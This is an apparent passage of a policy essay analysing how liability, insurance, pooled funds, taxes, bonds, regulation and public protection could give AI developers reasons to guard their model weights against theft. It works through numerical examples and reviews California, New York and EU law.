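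Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability for most AI harms because it makes a company pay for all the harm its product does, while other people enjoy many of the benefits without paying the company. A developer might respond by making its model refuse useful questions about medicines. The objection is weaker for theft, because a developer can guard its weights better without making the model less helpful. But a developer could avoid liability for theft by publishing its weights, which would leave nothing to steal. A strict rule for theft therefore needs to be combined with some liability for careless open release.

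Strict liability and negligence give a developer different reasons to buy the $5 billion defence. Suppose the chance of theft is 60% without it and 40% with it. As in the earlier estimate of γ = 9, a theft causes $10 billion of hacking damage and has a 0.5% chance of causing a $16 trillion pandemic. A liable developer pays damages up to its own value, on top of its private loss of $10 billion. Under strict liability, the defence lowers the chance that the developer has to pay damages. Under negligence, a developer that buys the defence pays no damages if the court accepts it as reasonable care.

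| Value of the developer | Saving under strict liability | Same, if victims win half the time | Saving under negligence | Same, if victims win half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $4.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $8.1 billion | $5.1 billion |
| $400 billion | $4.4 billion | $3.2 billion | $9.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| $1.3 trillion | $5.3 billion | $3.6 billion | $11.9 billion | $6.9 billion |

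The developer buys the defence if it saves more than $5 billion. Under strict liability, only the most valuable developer saves that much, and only if victims always win. Under negligence, the developer buys the defence in every row of the table, but this result depends on the favourable assumptions that courts know which defence is reasonable and award damages for financial losses. If victims win only one case in ten, because thefts stay hidden or causes are hard to prove, even the most valuable developer saves just $3 billion and does not buy the defence.

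A negligence claim may also fail if nobody could have protected the model from theft. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts judge how carefully a company carries out an activity, not whether it should have started. Ramakrishnan disagrees and cites a ruling that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. If a court applied this reasoning to weights, a developer that couldn't stop a state from stealing an extremely dangerous model might have a duty not to train it yet.

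### Harm that exceeds what the developer owns

The economist Steven Shavell analysed a basic limit of liability in a 1986 article, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to worry about any damage beyond what it could pay for.

Suppose a developer worth $400 billion takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million. But the developer can lose at most $400 billion, so its own expected loss is only $40 million. It would refuse to spend $50 million to remove the risk, although society would gain ten times that amount. A developer worth $1.3 trillion would have an expected loss of $130 million. In practice its expected loss would be lower, because its shares would fall as lawsuits were filed, leaving less for victims to collect.

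Ramakrishnan argues that negligence reduces this problem because careful companies can escape liability altogether. In one example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. Basic precautions cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk of disaster, advanced ones cost $50 million and leave 0.5%, and comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave 0.1%. The comprehensive precautions are best for society because they prevent $800 million more expected harm than the advanced ones for an extra $150 million.

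Under strict liability, the developer takes only the basic precautions, because the advanced ones cost $40 million more but reduce its expected payments by only $25 million. If a court applying negligence demands the advanced precautions, the developer complies, because $50 million is less than the $60 million it would expect to lose with the basic ones. But if the court demands the comprehensive precautions, complying costs $200 million, so the developer does better to keep the basic ones and risk bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan expects negligence to give a significant incentive for the comprehensive precautions too, but on these figures it does so only for a developer worth more than $30 billion. A court may therefore get more protection from a small company by demanding only precautions the company can afford.

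Leading developers are now far above that threshold. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) considered which AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion claim. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, many start-ups probably couldn't, and Trout was unsure about Anthropic, which was then worth about $60 billion. Anthropic is now worth more than $1 trillion and has $131 billion on hand. For the largest developers, the judgment-proof problem now mainly concerns catastrophes.

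A liability claim that threatens to bankrupt a developer can also make it more reckless. Ramakrishnan warns that such a company may gamble on earning enough to survive, since it has nothing more to lose if the gamble fails. After a disastrous theft, for example, a developer might rush out its next model with even less protection.

### Damages for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a way to make companies pay for disasters that would bankrupt them. If a developer's behaviour causes a small accident that could have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked, because ordinary damages cover only the harm that happened.

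In the example of the $400 billion developer, $460 million of the expected harm has no effect on the developer's choices. Suppose its behaviour also has a 1% chance of causing a near miss. The extra damages should then be

uncollectable expected harm / chance of a near miss = $460 million / 0.01 = $46 billion

The developer can pay that amount, and the prospect of paying it adds the missing $460 million to its expected loss. If near misses are rarer, the damages have to be larger, and they exceed everything the developer owns once a near miss is less than about 12 times as likely as the disaster.

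In a case of weight theft, a near miss might be an attack in which a gang uses a stolen model to make a dangerous virus but infects only three people. The court would charge the developer for the risk of a pandemic as well as for the harm to the three patients. But a thief could cause a disaster without warning. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that the plan deters large disasters only if they are associated with smaller, more likely incidents. A state that keeps stolen weights secret may cause no visible incident.

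The US Constitution is another obstacle. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. If the three patients received $30 million in total, a punitive award of $46 billion would be more than 1,500 times that amount. The court has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened, which gives Weil's plan some support, but nobody knows whether judges would accept such a large award.

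### What insurers could reward

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Insurance makes more money available to victims, and it could also turn a distant risk into a yearly bill for the developer.

Suppose an insurer provides $20 billion of cover and thinks there is a 5% chance each year that it will have to pay the full amount. It would charge $1 billion a year plus costs and profit. If an isolated network reduced that chance to 3%, the premium could fall by $400 million a year. The developer would save this money even if no theft happened.

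Insurance can also make a company careless, because someone else pays for its mistakes. Insurers reduce this danger by making the customer bear part of each loss, inspecting its defences and refusing to cover companies that lack basic precautions. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits cyber insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication (requiring more than a password to log in) standard.

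Weight theft is harder to insure than ordinary hacking because insurers have no past claims from which to calculate a premium. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue more broadly against relying on insurers in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, agrees with them that insurers will struggle to price each company's risk, but expects them to use rough measures such as a company's size and the industries it serves. Such a premium might discourage a developer from growing too fast, but it wouldn't reward one for guarding its weights better than a rival of the same size.

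The possible losses are also too large for insurers. Trout found that even the most heavily insured companies have no more than about $20 billion of cover. All American property and casualty insurers together had about $1.1 trillion of spare capital in 2023, or 7% of the cost of a $16 trillion pandemic.

Policies may also exclude attacks by states, the most important thieves. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts. The drug company Merck spent years fighting its insurers over a $1.4 billion claim for the NotPetya cyberattack, which the insurers called an act of war. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, and the parties settled in January 2024. By then Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, had told its insurers to exclude state-backed cyberattacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. Copying a file of weights wouldn't do that, but a later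 attack using the stolen model might, so the developer could be covered for the theft but not for the worst harm that followed.

Many insurers are ceasing to cover AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies. Start-ups such as Armilla AI and Testudo are trying to provide this coverage instead, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

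Trout takes cyber insurers' results in 2017 as evidence that they had priced their risk well. The NotPetya cyberattack cost insurers about $3 billion that year, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32% of their premiums in claims. But insurers covered less than a third of the attack's estimated $10 billion in damage, so these results are weak evidence of how they would cope with a disaster they had fully insured.

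Trout would require leading developers to insure against catastrophes and would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. The mutual could use the developers' own experts to inspect each company's defences. It would also ease the collective-action problem among developers, because each would have to help pay when a rival lost its weights. Trout would forbid developers from meeting the requirement with an insurer that covers only its owner, because the risk would stay with the developer.

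Insurance can't replace liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, points out that insurance alone won't make companies bear the costs they impose on others. A developer that nobody can successfully sue has no liability to insure. Insurers also never have to pay for thefts that nobody detects, so they have no reason to offer a discount for stopping a spy agency that would have kept the theft secret.

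### How nuclear operators share the cost

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when fear of unlimited claims was discouraging companies from building nuclear power stations. The operator of each large plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, paying up to about $166 million per reactor in instalments. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total to roughly $16.3 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to provide more. In 2024 Congress extended the arrangement to 2065.

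The shared layer gives every operator a reason to care about the worst-run plant in the country. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up its own inspectors, and the operators' mutual insurer considers their ratings when setting premiums for damage to the plants. An AI mutual would need to do something similar with security. Insurers paid about $71 million after the accident, and operators have never had to use the shared layer.

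The total is still small compared with the cost of a major disaster. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost about $190 billion, nearly 12 times as much as the American fund could pay. By limiting what operators owe, the Act deliberately leaves the rest of the risk with the public.

Suppose five AI developers copied this system. Each buys $20 billion of insurance and promises another $20 billion if any of the five has its weights stolen. One theft would then make available $20 billion from insurance and $100 billion from the promises. That $120 billion would easily cover $10 billion of hacking damage but less than 1% of a $16 trillion pandemic. Sharing the $100 billion gives developers more reason to inspect each other. But a careless developer pays only a fifth of it, so it has less reason to protect its own weights than if it had to pay the whole sum.

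The Price-Anderson Act can cover claims that result from theft or sabotage at nuclear plants, but it excludes acts of war. A similar scheme for AI with a broadly worded war exclusion might not pay for thefts by the states that developers find hardest to stop. Nuclear accidents are also much easier to trace than harm from a stolen model. Instruments can detect a radiation leak and people know where the reactor is, whereas a stolen model can do harm without anyone knowing it was stolen. An AI fund would therefore leave many victims of undetected thefts uncompensated.

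### A charge on the risk itself

A tax can avoid the problem of hidden thefts because it doesn't have to wait for one. If there are no transfers, the developer's costs in the Gordon-Loeb model differ from society's only by the expected harm to outsiders. If the government charges the developer exactly that amount, the developer's best choice is also society's:

ideal charge = probability of theft × external cost

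With an external cost of $90 billion, a developer with a 60% chance of theft would owe $54 billion in tax. The $5 billion defence lowers the chance to 40% and the tax to $36 billion. The developer saves $18 billion in tax and $2 billion of its own expected loss, which together equal the $20 billion that society saves. The government should subtract any transfers from the external cost before setting the tax. If the transfers are larger than the external cost, the ideal tax is negative.

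A bill of $54 billion would take most of a year's revenue from a company with Anthropic's sales. The government could return a fixed sum, such as $45 billion, to each developer. A developer with weak security would then pay $9 billion, and one with strong security would receive $9 billion. The refund wouldn't change the $18 billion difference between them, which encourages better security. But the full charge also discourages companies from building models too dangerous to be worth the risk, and the refund would remove that deterrent.

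A tax based on the probability of theft is hard to set because nobody can measure that probability. A regulator can count guards and check software, but it can't observe how often a foreign intelligence service would succeed. If the tax doesn't fall when security improves, it gives the developer no reason to improve security.

A practical substitute is a charge that falls with each security level an auditor confirms the developer has reached. Since security against states tends to come in large steps, the government might not need to set the charge precisely. The developer needs an extra $3 billion to make the $5 billion defence worthwhile, and an extra $19 billion to make the $20 billion defence against top-priority operations worthwhile. Any reduction between $3 billion and $19 billion per step would lead it to buy only the $5 billion defence, which is the right choice because the $20 billion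 one isn't worth its cost to society. The regulator would still have to decide whether the external cost exceeds $15 billion, because below that even the $5 billion defence isn't worth buying.

This charge applies before a theft and works just as well if nobody ever detects the theft. Its weakness is the audit, because a developer might do well on everything the auditor checks while a spy gets in through a supplier the auditor doesn't check. The charge would also reward a defence that is easy to verify over one that works better but is hard to inspect.

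### Bonds and general AI taxes

The government could instead require a developer to deposit money and forfeit it if someone steals the weights. Victims wouldn't have to prove fault or link the stolen model to an attack, and the developer couldn't avoid the loss by going bankrupt, because the money would already be set aside. The regulator would only have to know that a theft had happened, without measuring the developer's security.

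If officials confirm a fraction *q* of thefts, the deposit has to make up for the ones they miss:

ideal bond = external cost / *q*

For an external cost of $90 billion, the bond would have to be $180 billion if officials confirm half of all thefts and $900 billion if they confirm a tenth. A smaller bond, $30 billion in the first case and $150 billion in the second, would be enough to make the developer buy the $5 billion defence. The bond gives the developer a reason to prevent thefts it expects officials to confirm, but almost no reason to defend against a state that leaves no trace.

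A bond also gives the developer a powerful reason to hide a theft. Letting the developer forfeit less if it reports the theft would help. Suppose a developer with a $150 billion bond discovers a theft and thinks officials have a 20% chance of finding out on their own. Hiding the theft would cost it $30 billion on average, so it will report the theft if reporting costs less. But a discount doesn't help if the developer never discovers the theft.

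The catastrophe bond in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* differs from this deposit because investors supply the money, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a catastrophe meets the bond's terms, the investors lose their money. Regulators could require such bonds before they license a developer. Investors would demand more interest from a developer that seemed likely to cause a catastrophe, so the bond could reward good security as an insurance premium can. It would also bring in money from beyond the insurance industry. But investors would find the risk as hard to judge as insurers do, and the developer would lose much less in a catastrophe than if it had put up its own money.

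Most AI taxes now under discussion are not aimed at weight theft. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys proposals including a one-time tax on large AI companies' shares and taxes on computing power, AI services and the tokens that models process. It gives three reasons for taxing AI: to discourage harm, to share the costs and gains more fairly, and to pay for regulation.

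None of these taxes would do much for weight security by itself. Two developers with equal sales would pay the same tax on tokens, even if one kept its weights on an isolated network and the other gave every employee a copy. A token tax could even weaken security slightly. If it took a fifth of the profit that a theft would destroy, the developer's loss from a theft would fall from $10 billion to $8 billion, and the $5 billion defence would save it $1.6 billion instead of $2 billion. An ordinary profits tax avoids this if the developer can deduct its security spending, because it then reduces the cost and benefit of security by the same proportion.

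A tax credit for security would encourage developers to spend more on it. To make the $5 billion defence worth buying, the credit would have to cover more than 60% of the bill, because the developer gains only $2 billion from the defence. The credit applies before a theft, so it doesn't depend on detecting one, but taxpayers would also pay for some measures that developers would have bought without it. As with the audited charge, someone would have to check that the measures work.

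Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move taxed activities to other countries. A developer could similarly store copies of its weights where inspectors can't see them and local spies can reach them more easily. A security charge should therefore apply to every copy a developer holds, wherever it is stored.

General AI taxes could still help by paying for inspectors. Governments often can't match the salaries that AI companies offer technical experts, and Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the industry could provide steady funding for oversight. The US Congress can pass some tax laws with a simple majority in the Senate, while most other laws need 60 of 100 votes. Congress may therefore find it easier to raise money for security audits than to require them.

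## Could security rules or government protection close the gap?

A government could order a developer to buy the $5 billion defence against ordinary state operations, or provide some of the protection itself, instead of charging the developer for weak security. An order works even if nobody detects a theft. But officials have to know which defences are worth their cost and check that the developer's defences work.

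### When a rule works better than a price

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares safety rules with lawsuits. Companies often know more than officials about the risks they create, which is a reason to let them choose their own precautions and pay for any harm. Lawsuits can also cost less to run, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to check everyone. Rules work better if a company couldn't pay for the harm or if its victims might never sue.

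A companion paper puts this in a formula (Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*). A company spends *x* on precautions, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does *h* of harm to other people. Society wants the company to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. But if victims have a chance *q* of suing successfully, and the company owns *y*, it minimises

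*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Suppose victims win one case in ten. If a theft would do $90 billion of harm, the developer acts as if the harm were $9 billion. If the theft would do $5 trillion of harm and the developer is worth $400 billion, it acts as if the harm were $40 billion, because it can't pay more than it is worth. A security rule applies before any theft, so it doesn't depend on victims winning in court or on the developer being able to pay for the harm.

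The weakness of a rule is that officials can't see how much harm each company might do, so in Shavell's model they set one standard to suit the average. Suppose that stealing a leading model would cost society $100 billion, but stealing an older model that rivals had already matched would cost only $10 billion. The $5 billion defence lowers the chance of either theft by 20 percentage points. Requiring it for the leading model gains society $15 billion, while requiring it for the older one loses $3 billion. A rule that covers both kinds does more harm than good if there are more than five older models for each leading one.

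Shavell finds that rules and lawsuits together usually work better than either alone. The rule can then be less strict, because the fear of lawsuits leads the riskiest companies to do more than it requires. This fails if companies expect to pay for very little of the harm they cause. A developer facing secret theft by a state is close to that position, so nearly all the pressure to secure its weights would have to come from the rule. The rule could be less strict where the likely thieves are criminals whose victims would notice.

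Shavell also considers the case where officials know something about the risk that companies don't. If companies underestimate the danger, a rule can correct their mistake as well as their incentives. Intelligence agencies, for example, may know how often a particular state gets past defences like a developer's. That would be a good reason to set a stricter standard than developers think necessary.

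A rule gives more certainty but less flexibility than an audited security charge, which also applies before a theft. If officials set the charge at $2 billion when the developer needs an extra $3 billion to justify the defence, the developer pays the charge and stays vulnerable. A rule avoids this problem by requiring the defence. But suppose the same defence would save society only $20 billion and would cost one developer $25 billion because its computers are spread across dozens of sites. A $10 billion charge would let that developer pay instead, which is the right result, while a rule would force it to spend $5 billion more than the defence saves society.

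### What current law requires

Three laws deal directly with the security of model weights.

| Law | Duty | Does it set a security level? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a similar plan, described "in detail" | No | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
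| EU AI Act | Ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the most advanced models | Only in general terms | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must publish a plan that describes their practices for preventing outsiders and insiders from altering or transferring unreleased weights, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the law. A developer could comply by honestly describing protections that would stop criminals but not states. It can also black out details that would help an attacker, so readers may learn little about how good the plan is.

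California can fine a developer for breaking its own plan, which gives the developer a reason to promise less. The law weakens this incentive slightly by requiring a developer to publish and justify any important change to its plan within 30 days. It also protects staff responsible for safety risks if they report violations, which matters because an employee is much more likely than a state official to know that the company has skipped a security measure.

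The plan concerns "catastrophic" risks, and the law's definition leaves out some of the harm a thief could do. The definition includes expert help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human supervision. If a gang closely directed a stolen model to extort money from hospitals, the attack might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it did.

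The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed went further, requiring companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections, not just a published plan (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard*, 2025). The governor signed it in December 2025 but negotiated an amendment, which became law in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text closely follows California's law (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). The amendment also lowered the maximum fines, which had been $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

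New York's law still has one advantage over California's, an office funded by the large developers that can write further rules about what they must report or publish. The office could demand more information about security, but it is less clear whether it could require better security. Victims can't sue under the Act, and a developer can still argue that someone else, such as the thief, was responsible for the harm.

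Of the three laws, only the EU's directly requires developers to protect weights adequately. Developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The code is voluntary, and developers may comply in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Under the code, a developer chooses which attackers its security should stop, but it must include insiders, outside attackers who don't work for states, and any others it expects. A developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to attack should include it, but the code doesn't specify SL4 or any other security level. The developer must tell the EU's AI Office which attackers it chose, what protections it has and how far they match guidance such as RAND's. It must also decide whether the remaining risk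 of theft is acceptable before it continues developing the model. This could in principle stop a developer from training a model it can't protect, though the developer makes the first judgement.

The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This avoids spending billions to protect a model whose theft would add little harm. But the exemption could leave a dangerous model unprotected if it is worse than an open model in general but better at, say, designing viruses. A more serious gap is that the Act's duties mainly concern models placed on the European market. They may not cover a powerful model that a developer uses only for its own research, even though that might be the model a state most wants to steal.

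### Who has to report a theft

Suppose a gang steals a model in March and uses it to attack a hospital in September, injuring a patient. California and New York count the theft as a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury, so the developer might not have to report it for six months. Once the developer learns of the injury, it has 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York. Under the European code, it must report within five days of learning of the theft.

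An early warning could give hospitals time to install software updates and governments time to look for the thief. Waiting until someone is hurt to give the warning wastes the period when it would help most. But a reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer never discovers the theft.

American investors may learn of a theft sooner than California officials do. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a company with publicly traded shares must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The rule now affects Anthropic. But because the test is about the private loss, a company might not have to disclose that a spy agency had copied its weights if it lost no customers, even though the theft could matter a great deal to everyone else.

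The fines for hiding a theft are also tiny compared with the possible cost of revealing it. A developer that expected bad publicity to reduce its value by $10 billion wouldn't disclose a theft just to avoid a $1 million fine. It would have more reason to worry about an employee leaking the news or shareholders suing it for fraud.

### What the fines can deter

The $5 billion defence would save the hypothetical developer only $2 billion in losses, so a fine would have to be at least $3 billion to change its decision. To fine it that much, California would have to prove 3,000 separate violations and impose the maximum fine of $1 million for each. If the developer never promised to buy the defence, not buying it isn't a violation.

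The American fines can still deter lies about security and failures to publish a plan, because a developer can tell the truth and publish at little expense. They might also lead a developer to take a promised precaution that costs a few hundred thousand dollars. A broken promise could cost the developer more in a negligence suit than in fines, since the victim could use it as evidence of carelessness.

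The European fine comes much closer. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $67 billion a year, 3% of sales is about $2 billion. The Act uses the previous year's sales, so the maximum would be lower for a fast-growing company. A single maximum fine would reach $3 billion only if the developer had annual sales of $100 billion, and even then it would be enough only if the developer was certain to pay it. A company with sales of $400 billion could be fined $12 billion, and it would buy the defence if that cut its chance of the fine by more than 25 percentage points.

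The EU has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026, and it can also order a company to withdraw a model. If a developer with $67 billion in annual sales made a fifth of them in Europe, losing that market would cost it about $13 billion a year in revenue. That makes withdrawal a stronger threat than the fine, but regulators may hesitate to order it for a model that European businesses rely on. The requirement for "adequate" security also leaves the developer plenty of room to argue that it has complied.

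### What politicians and companies have proposed

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

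How much the Accord improves weight security will depend mostly on those standards. They could require a company to control who can copy its weights, which would give an auditor something definite to check. If they require only a security policy, the Accord will add little to California's law. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that breaks one risks embarrassment and the government's displeasure, but not a fine set by law.

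Three bills in Congress would go further, though none is law yet. According to Transformer's December article, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so it wouldn't force developers to meet a particular security level. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A regulator could use that power to demand better security, but a thief can steal the model before the developer applies for approval. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see whether staff follow the security rules. It would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, which could give developers time to improve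 their defences. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and a model released today may be out of date by then.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal modelled on American aircraft certification, deals better with the timing. A developer would need permission before training a model above a certain size, and the regulator would first check the developer's security measures. This would protect models that are never released. The regulator would also have to predict how dangerous a model will be before it is trained, and the proposal recognises that a limit based on computing power may catch some harmless models.

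Anthropic (2026) published proposals in June, aimed mainly at the US government. Developers would have to report any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights within 15 days, even if no one had been harmed. This would close the largest gap in the reporting rules of California and New York. Developers would also have to test their defences against outsiders and insiders and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. Government agencies might eventually run some of those tests.

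The framework requires security "scaled to the consequences of compromise" but doesn't name a level, although Anthropic's own safety policy recommends roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models. Anthropic proposes fines that would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, but it lists them for failing to evaluate models, publish a safety framework or report incidents, not for failing to protect the weights. A government that adopted the framework would therefore still have to decide how much security to require and what to do about a developer that fell short.

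### Why the public might pay for some of the protection

Economists call a lighthouse a public good because it helps every passing ship, including ships whose owners paid nothing for it. Private companies tend to provide too few public goods, since each hopes somebody else will pay.

Some defence against foreign states is similar. Suppose an intelligence agency can disrupt a foreign hacking unit for $1 billion, which lowers the chance of theft by five percentage points at each of three AI developers. If a theft would cost each developer $10 billion, the operation saves each one $500 million. None of them would pay $1 billion for it alone, although together they gain $1.5 billion, and outsiders gain as well. The developers also couldn't carry out the operation themselves, since private companies can't legally break into foreign computers, arrest spies or impose sanctions.

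Guarding one company's data centre is different because much of the benefit goes to that company. The $5 billion defence saves the developer $2 billion. If taxpayers paid for all of it, they would be covering a share that the developer has good reason to pay itself. The case for public money is strongest for protection that helps many developers, and for the part of a company's security that benefits outsiders.

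American nuclear law shows one way to divide security work between companies and the government. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, excuses nuclear plant owners from adding special protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". Owners don't have to buy anti-aircraft missiles, for example, because defending the country is the military's job. Officials adopted the rule in 1967, after an opponent of two planned reactors in Florida argued that the reactors should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba.

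Under separate rules, a nuclear plant's owner must still be able to stop a specified group of attackers, who may have weapons, vehicle bombs, help from an insider and the ability to carry out a cyberattack. The government keeps the details secret and sends mock attackers to test each plant at least once every three years. The line between the owner's responsibility and the government's has also moved. In 2007 regulators decided that plants' guards didn't have to be able to stop an attack by aircraft, but in 2009 they required the designers of new reactors to study what would happen if a large airliner hit one.

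An AI law could similarly make developers responsible for stopping criminals, ordinary insiders and many routine state operations, and leave the most determined state attacks to the government. But copying the 1967 exemption word for word would be a mistake. An air raid is rare and obviously the work of an enemy, and the threat of retaliation helps prevent it, whereas states steal secrets in peacetime, often without being identified, and seldom suffer much retaliation. A developer also can't know whether the person trying to bribe its engineer works for a gang or a spy agency, and the same precautions help against both.

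A better rule would define the developer's duty by what an attacker can do rather than whom the attacker works for. The secret list of attackers used in nuclear security works this way. The government could update an AI version as states' methods improved and test developers against it without publishing the weaknesses it knew about. The government would also have to defend against attacks beyond the developer's duty, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for stopping the most dangerous ones.

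### Subsidies, contracts, intelligence and public facilities

The simplest form of help is a subsidy. A little over $3 billion would persuade the hypothetical developer to buy the $5 billion defence. Raising taxes to fund it also has a cost, because people work and invest less. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 30 cents, the subsidy costs society about $900 million more, which is small compared with the $15 billion that society gains if the model is well ahead of its rivals.

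The gain is much smaller if three developers have equally good models. In the earlier example, society gained $4.7 billion if all three bought the defence and lost slightly if only one did. Subsidising all three would cost taxpayers about $9 billion. It would also cost the economy an extra $2.7 billion, which would reduce the net gain to $2 billion. The government should pay only if all three agree to take part.

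Many voters would also ask why they should give billions of dollars to a company worth more than $1 trillion, when a rule would get the same defence without using their money. Subsidies also make dangerous models cheaper to develop, so companies may build more of them. A subsidy for research into new defences, such as a secure chip, is easier to justify because every developer could benefit.

The government can also buy AI only from developers that meet a security standard. At a profit margin of 30%, it would have to offer about $10 billion of extra sales to provide the missing $3 billion. The contract would also have to cover every copy of the weights. Otherwise, a developer might protect the army's copy well, but a thief could steal the same weights from the less secure servers it uses for ordinary customers.

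The Pentagon's experience shows why buyers need to check whether suppliers follow security rules. The Pentagon required companies that held sensitive military information to follow a list of security measures, but for years it largely relied on them to assess themselves. In 2019 its inspector general examined a group of contractors and found that they weren't following the requirements consistently. The Pentagon has since begun to require outside assessments for many contracts.

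Sharing intelligence costs much less than a subsidy. An agency could tell a developer which suppliers a foreign state has compromised, or warn it about a suspicious job applicant. Anthropic's framework proposes two-way channels for sharing information about threats, with legal protection for companies that use them. But agencies may refuse to share their best information because doing so could reveal their sources, and many AI researchers are foreign citizens who can't easily get security clearances. Intelligence also doesn't change who bears the losses from a theft, so a developer that already knows the risk and finds the defence too expensive would still turn it down.

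The most ambitious option is a secure data centre that the government owns or runs. In the earlier example, protection against top-priority state operations cost $20 billion and saved society only $10 billion, so it wasn't worth buying for one model. But if one government site could protect three leading models for the same $20 billion, and each theft would do separate harm, the site would save society $30 billion. Smaller developers could also rent space there and get protection they couldn't afford to build themselves.

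But one site holding several models is also an attractive target, since a single break-in might expose them all. Government control doesn't guarantee secrecy. Los Alamos, where the United States designed the first atomic bombs, had soldiers, fences and censors, yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A public facility would need better protection than a good private one.

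### Objections

**Companies may comply without becoming secure.** An inspector can easily confirm that staff have taken a training course or that a firewall is switched on, but will find it harder to tell whether a skilled spy could still get in. Outdated rules can also divert money from defending against new threats. The remedy is to test results, as the nuclear regulators do. Skilled people would try to steal a harmless file that resembles the weights. These tests have limits, because the government hackers who run them may be less persistent than a real enemy.

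Regulators also need good staff to judge the results. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the European code's security chapter urged the EU to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, change its hiring rules and update the chapter perhaps every two years. AI can change a lot in two years, but the chapter can stay useful for longer than a list of specific products because it describes aims and lets developers use alternative measures.

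**Rules may protect the largest companies from competition.** A $5 billion defence would cost a developer with $67 billion in annual revenue about 7% of that revenue. A developer with $2 billion couldn't afford it. Large companies know this, so their support for a rule doesn't prove that it serves the public. Anthropic supported SB 53, while several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for changes, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

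Exempting companies with low revenue helps new competitors, but a small company with an unusually dangerous model may need strong protection more than a large one with an ordinary model. The European exemption for models that are worse than an open one handles this better, because it depends on what a theft would add to what is already openly available. New companies usually start behind the leaders, so they would often qualify. A company that reached the frontier would lose the exemption, and renting space in a public facility might then be its only affordable way to comply.

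**Security slows research.** A rule requiring every developer in a country to work on an isolated network would delay all their models. Some people would welcome the delay because it would give safety research more time. Others worry about foreign rivals that wouldn't have to follow the rule.

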